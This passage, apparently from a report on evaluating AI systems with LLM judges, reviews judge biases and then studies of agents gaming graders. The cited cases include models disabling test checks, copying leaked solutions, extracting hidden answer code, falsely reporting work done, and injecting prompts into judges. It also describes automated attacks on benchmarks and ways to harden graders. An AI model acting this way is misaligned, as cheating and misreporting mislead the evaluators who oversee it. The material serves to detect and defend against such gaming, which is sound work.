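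Each judge gave numerical scores. The researchers converted these into verdicts using a cut-off chosen for each judge so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits. Without this requirement, a judge that changed its verdict at random would have looked sensitive to real edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of real ones.

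| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Scope: stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
| Scope: extension to another field | 44.5% |
| Scope: one observation restated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Scope: wider population | 29.9% |
| Strength: conditions removed | 37.9% |
| Strength: intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Strength: hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Harmless: clauses reordered | 8.4% |
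| Harmless: level of formality | 5.3% |
| Harmless: formatting | 2.9% |

The judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits, by 12.1 points on average (interval 5.2 to 18.9). The gap was in this direction for all seven judges, though it was only 0.3 points for Llama 4 Scout. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the real edits, and Llama 4 Scout did so after 9.3%.

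These judges are mostly small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. Chen and colleagues say they covered four domains, but they don't report results for each one. They also claim in the abstract that telling a model to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength, and they mention tests of combined judges in the conclusion. They acknowledge elsewhere that they didn't run either experiment.

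The main result still shows that an agreement figure can miss a systematic error. If a set of labelled answers contains few subtle overstatements, a judge that can't detect them will still agree with people nearly all the time. Superficial features can also predict the labels. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs that used only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On MT-Bench, one of these programs predicted 67.4% of people's choices between two chatbots' answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that 21 LLM judges matched 79% to 85% of the human choices on the same benchmark. Surface features alone therefore seem enough to achieve at least half of an LLM judge's improvement over guessing.

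### Order of presentation

When a judge compares two answers, their order can decide the winner. To check for this, an evaluator presents every pair in both orders. If the judge picks the first answer both times, it is choosing by position, because swapping the order puts a different answer first.

Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. They switched off the models' reasoning, so the figures may differ in normal use.

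A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another, so evaluators have to measure it on their own material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a dataset of summaries, the same model picked whichever answer came second in 273 of the 329 pairs where order affected its choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test, but in *BayesJudge* it picked whichever answer came second in 794 of the 908 affected pairs.

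The usual remedy is to count a win only if an answer wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. This cancels the effect of position but discards information. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four older families of open models reversed their choice on 55.4% of pairs, so more than half of the comparisons became ties. Noise alone can't explain this rate, because a judge choosing at random would reverse only half of its choices. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order matters most when the answers are close in quality, so the remedy is likely to discard the most information on these pairs, where a comparison is most needed.

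*DIAL* (2026) proposes estimating the order effect as a separate term in a statistical model and calibrating the result on a limited number of human comparisons. This could preserve more information, but it requires human labels. The company's judge reads one answer at a time, so it has no answer order to swap. The company can instead reorder the criteria in the prompt and check whether any grades change.

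### Length and format

Early LLM judges often preferred longer answers. Among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single set of instructions. A low correlation also doesn't rule out bias. If the longer answers in a sample are slightly worse and the judge overrates them, the two effects can cancel out.

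A more direct test for length bias is to pad an answer and leave it otherwise unchanged. Another is to pair a long answer with the wrong question. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long medical answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions.

An evaluator can strip out formatting before grading, but the judge then can't give credit for formatting that may be useful, such as a numbered list for a customer following ten steps. Matching the lengths of good and bad answers in a test set can also create the opposite bias. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing judges, kept the right answers no longer than the wrong ones to avoid rewarding a preference for length. As a result, Chen and colleagues found, choosing the shorter answer is correct on 59.7% of pairs, which gives an advantage to judges that prefer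 short answers.

### Preference for the judge's own or related models

Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

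D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is best, so a positive D means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Both terms concern the same answer, so writing better answers does not by itself raise D. D averaged 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26) and was positive for all eight models. The preference persisted without a rubric, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places.

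Awuni and colleagues show that a simpler measure confounds bias with answer quality. They first compared how much each judge supported its own family with how much it supported other families. Qwen looked biased by 16 points, and Yi looked unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the weakest, and the measure correlated with quality at 0.95. When they instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points, and the range across all four families was 3.4 to 8.4 points.

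Familiar writing may explain part of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also supports this explanation. Its judges assessed sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared pool, which removed any difference in writing style. The preference disappeared when the sets had no source labels. However, judges scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

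Other results are mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of three model families. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma judges overrated one Gemma model by nearly 11 points on a health benchmark, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses a regression on pass-or-fail grades to separately estimate how strict each judge is, how good each model's responses are, and whether judges are more lenient toward models from their own family. It found that judges were modestly more lenient toward those models.

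In Afrasyab's medical study, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers as safer than outside judges did, which is a reason to choose a judge from another model family. But an outside judge has its own preferences, and even the average of seven outside judges isn't ground truth. The company should compare both the same-family judge and the outside judge with staff labels on the same answers. Criteria that are easier to verify may also help, since judges in the rubric study showed comparatively little bias on whether a response had followed instructions.

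### Wording of the instruction and repeated runs

There is less evidence about how the wording of a judge's instructions affects its grades. In the rubric study, judges overrated their own outputs more when a criterion described a fault than when it described a merit. The company can test for wording effects by asking the judge in one run whether each answer is acceptable and in another whether it is unacceptable. It can also paraphrase the instructions and count how many grades change.

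If many grades change when the judge's prompt is reworded, averaging over several wordings will make the grades more stable, but it won't remove an error that all the wordings share. The company should measure the final version's errors on the locked test portion.

A judge can grade identical input differently, as the MCP-Atlas judge did when it reversed its verdicts. When Chen and colleagues had their judges score the same sentences again at temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its score only 41% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite always did. They had fixed the provider for each judge because hosting providers may run different versions of a model.

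Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs with caching switched off, so that the service can't return a stored answer. Taking the majority grade reduces random variation but not systematic errors. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability (0.992) of the judges they tested for consistency, but also the largest position bias.

### Judges of harmful output

A judge that works well on one kind of material may fail on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this problem in judges that decide whether a model gave a harmful response to a dangerous request. Researchers use these judges to calculate attack success rates, usually the share of requests for which an attack gets at least one response the judge labels harmful.

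The study varied the attack (five methods), the model under attack (four open models) and the subject of the request (100 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark). People labelled 6,642 responses on a five-point scale and counted level 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 of these, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

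Average accuracy was close to that, although the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The three changes also interacted. On direct requests with no special attack, the HarmBench judge correctly graded 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Adjusting the cut-off didn't help much. JailJudge, another of the four, ranked harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B above harmless ones only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

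These figures don't mean that safety judges are usually no better than chance. People labelled only responses that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful, so the test left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to grade. The judges are also older models, and newer ones may grade harmful responses better. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, but that benchmark doesn't include attacks.

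The results matter more for attack success rates, because those rates depend on the flagged responses. Flagging a harmless response is a false reject, and repeated attempts make at least one false reject more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the errors are independent, 100 harmless responses will produce at least one flag 63% of the time. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false rejects and the lowest afterwards.

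The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. This probably lowers the rate too much for attacks that produce many flagged responses, because only one has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. If people confirm 22% of flagged responses, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is about 92%, assuming independence. The true share is also unclear, because the paper counts 1,437 harmful responses, which is 22% of the total, but gives the figure as 78%. The lower percentage is more likely, since the paper also reports that responses became rarer at each higher level of harm.

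Published success rates that rely on a single flagged response per request may therefore be much too high, particularly for attacks with many attempts. But they aren't reliable upper limits, because nobody labelled the responses the fifth judge let through, some of which may have been harmful. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. Having people check those responses until they confirm that one is harmful would be safer still.

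They also offer a benchmark of the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. Using only these requests makes the scores more reliable but leaves out the kinds of harm that judges find hardest to recognise.

### Panels of judges

Evaluators often try to reduce these errors by combining several judges. Suppose three judges each wrongly pass 20% of unacceptable answers. A majority vote wrongly passes 10.4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they all make the same mistakes.

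Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. He then estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The errors of the nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

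The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because an evaluator needs labels to identify the best one. Without labels, using a panel at least reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge. Kohli notes that earlier research found panels better than the average single judge.

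Choosing more varied judges doesn't eliminate shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and shared errors remained after changes to the model family, prompt style or training seed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request but consistently contradicted the human labels. The choice of judges still affects the result, however. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

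A panel of LLM judges can reduce one model's bias toward its own answers, especially if that model doesn't vote on them, but it can't correct a mistake most of its members make. If the company's judge accepts false reports of refunds, other language models reading the same conversation may accept them too. A program that checks the payment records would probably help more than another judge.

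## Attacking the grader before the evaluated system does

The company measured its judge's error rates on ordinary replies that nobody had selected for passing. Those rates become a poor guide once the assistant, or anyone working on it, keeps trying until something passes. If the company has the assistant redraft each reply until the judge accepts it, the pass rate will be 100%, however bad the replies are. Suppose 90% of drafts are acceptable and the judge keeps the 97.8% sensitivity and 50% specificity it had on the random sample. About 95% of the accepted replies will then be acceptable. The gap between the pass rate and the share of acceptable replies is far larger for a system that is usually wrong.

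### Why more attempts don't help

Let p be the chance that one attempt is correct, s the grader's sensitivity, and f its false-accept rate, which is one minus its specificity. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability ps, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The grader therefore accepts any one attempt with probability

a = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose the system stops at its first accepted attempt. If that is attempt number k, the grader must have rejected the k − 1 attempts before it, which happens with probability (1 − a)^(k−1). This factor is the same whether attempt k is correct or wrong, so it cancels:

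P(correct, given accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.10, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, this is 0.095 / 0.14, or about 68%. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the same share of them are wrong:

| Attempts per task | Tasks with an accepted answer | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
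| 10 | 78% | 53% | 25% |
| No limit | 100% | 68% | 32% |

This grader rejects 95% of wrong answers, yet almost a third of the answers it accepts are wrong, because wrong attempts outnumber correct ones nine to one. If the system were right 90% of the time, 99.4% of the answers the same grader accepted would be correct. Reducing false accepts helps much more here than reducing false rejects. Halving the false accept rate f raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 68% to 81%, while perfect sensitivity raises it only to 69%.

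A weak model with unlimited attempts can't always catch up with a strong one, because some of the answers that pass the grader are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval, using its original unit tests as the grader and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried. When the researchers subtracted points for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even assuming free computing. The models are old, but the argument applies to any grader that makes false accepts.

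### When the attempts are not alike

The derivation assumes that every attempt has the same p, s and f, and that neither the system's mistakes nor the grader's depend on earlier attempts. But tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of success per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, so that p still averages 0.10. After one attempt per task, 68% of accepted answers are correct, as before. That share falls to 58% with up to ten attempts and to 41% with no limit, because the late acceptances come mostly from tasks the system can't do.

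Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. They grouped questions by how many attempts a model needed before the checker had accepted one answer and rejected another, then had experts re-examine a sample of the accepted answers. The experts found that 28% of these answers were wrong on questions that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two LLM judges that reviewed the answers put the last figure at only 24% and 13%.

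Dependence between attempts can also have the opposite effect. If the system keeps submitting the same wrong answer and the grader always rejects it, further attempts add nothing. It is worse if the system learns from its rejections and moves toward whatever the grader wrongly accepts. If it finds a trick that always fools the grader, and uses it whenever it doesn't have a correct answer, f rises to 1. In the example above, fewer than 10% of accepted answers would then be correct. Ordinary answers rarely contain such a trick, so the company's labelled sample is unlikely to reveal it, and somebody has to search for it deliberately.

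### Leaked solutions and grader gaming

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its own past evaluations for cheating. They divide the cheating they found into solution contamination, where the system gets information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

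| Benchmark | What some models did | Category | Runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Found published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code, where someone had already fixed the bug | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to make the tests pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
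| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws), internal version | Overwhelmed the target server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Solution contamination happens during the test, so it can affect even a benchmark written after the model was trained. Blocking the internet doesn't always prevent it. CAISI once discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file left within their reach.

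The model's motives don't matter here. According to CAISI's *Background*, a solution undermines the measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or could have known better. By this definition, the company's assistant is gaming the judge whenever it passes by reporting a refund it never issued, even by mistake. If it copies the reply that staff once sent to the same customer, the solution has leaked.

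According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it gave each transcript to several LLM reviewers, with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case. The percentages are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cheating. The newest model in these logs was GPT-5.

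### Auditing from the defender's side

Reading transcripts reveals cheating only after it has happened. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, attack the benchmark first. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark grades, list its weaknesses, and build a working exploit. They also offer a 30-question checklist for people who design benchmarks. The company could use the same approach on its own graders:

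1. Map what the assistant can influence. For everything a grader reads, the company asks who could have written it. The judge reads the customer's messages, the assistant's reply and the results of its tool calls. The refund check reads payment records, which the assistant changes through the refund tool.
2. Check that the assistant and the graders are separate. The graders should run where the assistant can't reach them, and the reference answers should be out of its sight. An LLM judge also needs a prompt that clearly marks off the assistant's text, because the judge could otherwise take a sentence in the reply as an instruction.
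3. Submit empty and nonsensical work. Wang and colleagues treat any task that gives points for an empty response as flawed. The company should also try irrelevant text, replies that list every possible answer, and damaged files. In one benchmark, a submission that crashed the scoring code got no score, and later steps didn't treat the missing score as a failure.
4. Search for a high score without the task being done. BenchJack's exploits must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test. Without this rule, an auditor could "break" any benchmark by editing the results.
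5. Repair the flaws, then start again from the first step, because a repair changes what the grader reads and trusts.

### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular agent benchmarks. On nine of them, it built exploits that got nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. The tenth, AgentBench, combines several kinds of task, and the exploit worked on fewer of them. BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws in eight classes. The last column counts the benchmarks whose main exploit relied on each class, and some relied on two:

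| Class | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The system and the grader share an environment, so changes made by one affect the other | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The system can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Running the system's input as code | The grader executes text that the system wrote | 2 |
| Judge prompt injection | Text in the answer can act as an instruction to an LLM judge | 0 |
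| Weak string matching | The grader looks for words or numbers that an unrelated answer could contain | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task, or gives credit after an error | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on a result that the system could have produced or altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The system has powers that the task doesn't need | 0 |

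The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how vulnerable it is. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone, but they can turn a minor flaw into a serious one.

How well repairs worked depended on the benchmark's original design. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost stopped working on nearly every benchmark. But when BenchJack ran a new attack on the repaired versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Patches are easy to get around when the evaluated system and the grader share an environment, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign.

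The four benchmarks with sounder designs went through three rounds of attack and repair. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10% on all four. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits there. The coding agent Claude Code carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so it may have missed the same weaknesses in both roles.

### Attacks without sight of the grader

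BenchJack can read the grading code, which most evaluated systems can't. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first tested models that couldn't see the graders' code. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the instructions for 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, and told the models to pass without doing the work.

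In total, 4,848 attempts passed. An LLM judge classified 75% of these as cheating and the rest as honest solutions. The cheating covered 409 tasks (22%). People reviewed the first 49 of these tasks and agreed with the judge on all of them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 47 of 89 tasks (53%) were exploitable, while BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. The share of exploitable tasks therefore can't be interpreted without a description of the attacker. The difference here presumably reflects what each attacker could see.

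Many tasks had several independent weaknesses. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes, and agents found three unrelated ways to fake the evidence the grader checks. In another, the agent had to write a program that diagnoses failing disks. One agent's program ignored the diagnostic data and guessed each disk's health from its file name. Fixing one weakness leaves the others open, so Zeng and colleagues designed a repair method that keeps attacking the grader after each fix.

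### Hardening a grader without shutting out good work

In their method, a program first runs the reference solution and records which files it changes. From then on, it copies only files in those locations to a separate environment for grading. Two agents, a hacker and a fixer, then work in a loop. The hacker reads the grader's code and tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer proposes a repair to the grader, the agent's environment, or the list of files to copy.

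Each repair must pass three checks. A reviewer must confirm that it hasn't weakened a real requirement or changed the task, every known honest solution must still pass, and a fresh agent that has seen neither the grader nor a solution must solve the task. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but the repair had left out a file that a new, legitimate solution needed. The fresh agent's attempt failed, so the fixer restored the file.

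A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the hardening on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Three stronger models then attacked the result. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5:

| Graders | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks using published tricks | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
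| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the published tricks but did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the code. Repeated repair reduced that attacker's success rate, but with diminishing returns. The first two rounds lowered it from 96.1% to 76.8%, and the last five only from 67.0% to 63.1%.

The three checks on repairs were worth having, because without them the success rate of honest attempts fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, though the rate for informed attacks also fell further, to 57.5%. A grader that rejects everything can't be exploited, so an audit that counts only successful attacks will favor graders that reject good work. If the company tightens its refund check after an attack, it should rerun the correct variants from its earlier tests.

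Letting the hacker see the grader also helped. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access, informed attacks by Opus 5 on the final graders succeeded 91.2% of the time. A company that tests its graders with a weaker model than the one it will evaluate can partly compensate by giving the weaker model the grader's code.

### Attacks on graders that agents write

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well graders written by AI agents resist attack. Nineteen models wrote graders for 222 tasks, and the researchers ran the graders on 4,993 prepared solutions that the models hadn't seen. Of these solutions, 798 were attacks, which exploited missing checks, faked signs of success, or interfered with the grading. The average false-accept rate on attacks ranged from 0.8% for graders written by GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% for those written by Qwen3.7 Plus.

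GPT-5.6 Sol's graders accepted only 0.8% of attacks, but they also accepted only 56.8% of correct solutions. On tasks graded by the resulting state of an environment, they accepted no attacks and just 23.0% of correct solutions. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, most false rejects came from graders that rejected every solution to their task. The study's main score, Youden's J in percentage points, falls when graders reject correct solutions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 62.1, although its graders accepted 7.4% of attacks.

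These rates probably understate the danger from a system that can adapt its attacks to its grader, because Yin and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance. Graders written by several models accepted the attacks no more often than wrong solutions in general. Claude Opus 4.8's graders, for example, accepted 13.5% of attacks and 13.7% of all wrong solutions.

### Re-checking scores already recorded

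An evaluator who already has a set of scores can examine the passes one by one. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, apply four checks. They run the benchmark's grader again on the saved output, trace where the values in the answer came from, compare the agent's final report with what happened, and repeat the task five times. They trust a pass only if it clears all four. These are the numbers of recorded passes that failed each check on two benchmarks, and a pass can fail more than one:

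| Check | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the grader again didn't confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| The answer had no traceable source, or the check reached no verdict | 31 | 19 |
| The agent made a seriously false claim about its work | 7 | 12 |
| The result changed between runs | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The second check, which comes closest to detecting gaming, looks for answers that match the reference but appear in nothing the agent read or computed. It flagged 1 in 22 gradable passes on Agents' Last Exam for Claude Opus 5 and 10 in 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People confirmed every flag for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the check is easy to evade. When the researchers planted reference answers in honest runs, it caught 36 of the 38 that had no visible source but only 2 of the 45 that a script had written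 out.

The study is better evidence that one recorded pass is a poor measure of an agent's reliability than that most passes are fraudulent. The table's 77% figure for Agents' Last Exam is not the share of passes that were false. Some tasks failed the first check only because nobody could run the grader offline. Unstable results aren't false either, since an agent that succeeds in three of five runs did succeed in those three. Instability was by far the most common problem on Terminal-Bench.

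### Three time horizons for one model

How an evaluator treats cheating can decide the verdict. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the estimate in three ways:

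| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

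The company could face the same choice. Suppose it finds that 30 of the 920 passing answers reported refunds the assistant never issued, and that the other grades are right. The assistant scores 89.0% if the company counts the 30 as failures, which misses the standard, and 91.8% if it discards them, which meets it. The company should count them as failures, because those customers didn't get their money.

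If a safety case relies on low scores, counting cheating as failure is the less cautious choice, because a system that cheated on a hacking exercise might also have been able to solve it honestly. As with answers that could be graded either way, the evaluator should choose in advance a rule that suits the claim, and also report the score under the alternative rules.

### Exploitable is not the same as exploited

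Defenders of a benchmark can fairly object that a flaw doesn't invalidate the scores unless a system used it. An audit can find that every task is exploitable even when no system on the leaderboard has cheated. BenchJack was designed to cheat, and Zeng and colleagues told their models to. In CAISI's logs, where nobody had asked for cheating, it occurred in less than 1% of runs on two of the three benchmarks.

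The objection is right about past scores, but it offers limited reassurance. CAISI found many more attempts to cheat than successes, but some attempts failed only because the grader had a defence. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, several models edited the tests, which the scoring system restores before grading. Systems have also exploited known flaws without an auditor's help. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour suggests that the low cheating rates of older models may not carry over to newer ones.

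An audit can reveal ways to earn a high score without doing the task, and transcripts help to show whether a system used them. If an audit finds a flaw in tasks that a system has already attempted, the evaluator can search the transcripts for signs that the system exploited it, or repair the tasks and run them again. Rerunning the repaired tasks is more reliable, because a reviewer can miss cheating that leaves no clear trace. When developers train a system on a grader's scores, they should fix known flaws without waiting for evidence of exploitation, because training rewards any exploit the system finds.

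### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack proves that a grader can accept wrong work, but a failed attack proves only that a particular attacker didn't find a way with the information and number of tries it had. Zeng and colleagues' final graders resisted about 88% of attacks by Opus 5 when it had no hints, and the same graders resisted 37% when it could read their code.

Trying only known tricks can be especially misleading. After separation, attacks based on published tricks succeeded less often than attacks with no hints (18.3% versus 30.1%), perhaps because the hints led the attacker to try methods that no longer worked. CAISI drew a similar lesson from experiments on agent hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Even when a system withstands known attacks, new ones may reveal other weaknesses.

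The number of attempts also matters. Of 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally exploit without hints, 201 withstood three further attempts after hardening. But an attack that succeeds 63% of the time will fail three times in a row in about one case in 20, so three failures are weak evidence that any single task is secure. By the same reasoning, 100 independent failures would put the success rate below about 3%, though only for that attacker using that approach.

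When the company reports that nobody broke its graders, it should say which model or person attacked them, whether the attacker could read the rubric and code, how many attempts the attacker made, and what the attacker was trying to achieve. The company should attack its graders again whenever it changes one or evaluates a more capable assistant.

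## Correcting the reported score for grader error

The company can use error rates measured on a random sample to correct its 92% for ordinary answers, but those rates stop applying once a system has searched for answers that pass. In the 200 answers that staff labelled to measure agreement, the judge made 10 false accepts and 4 false rejects. At the same rates, its 1,000 grades would include about 50 false accepts and 20 false rejects. That is 30 more false accepts than false rejects, and the sample misses the standard if the difference is above 20. But an estimate based on 14 errors is rough, so the company also needs a margin of error for the correction.

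### Why the raw pass rate is biased

A judge passes most of the acceptable answers and some of the unacceptable ones. If θ is the true share of acceptable answers, the expected pass rate is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The company's judge has a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 50%. If 90% of the assistant's answers were acceptable, the judge would correctly pass 88% of all answers and pass another 5% by mistake, for a pass rate of 93%.

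Whether the raw pass rate is too high or too low depends on θ. The two kinds of error cancel when θ equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 95.7% for this judge. The raw pass rate overstates θ for any assistant below that level and understates it for any assistant above it. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, whose errors cancel at 75%. The usual 95% interval around that judge's raw pass rate almost never contained the true share, except at a few values of θ.

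### Solving for the true share

The equation can be solved for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J. For the company, the estimate is (0.92 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.478, or 87.9%.

Its uncertainty has three sources: the 1,000 grades, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. Writing q₁ for sensitivity, q₀ for specificity, n for the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers that staff labelled, the variance is approximately

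[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

The three terms in the brackets are 0.000074, 0.000183 and 0.000093. Their sum more than quadruples when divided by J². The standard error is 3.9 points, so the 95% interval is 80.2% to 95.6%. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which improves accuracy in small samples. Here it gives almost the same result, 80.0% to 95.3%.

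The method assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers as on the 1,000. The two sets don't need the same mix of good and bad answers, so the company could add extra failures to the labelled set, as long as the judge detects them about as often as the assistant's usual failures. If the company added only obvious mistakes, it would overestimate the judge's specificity and correct the score too little.

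### Subtracting the judge's average error

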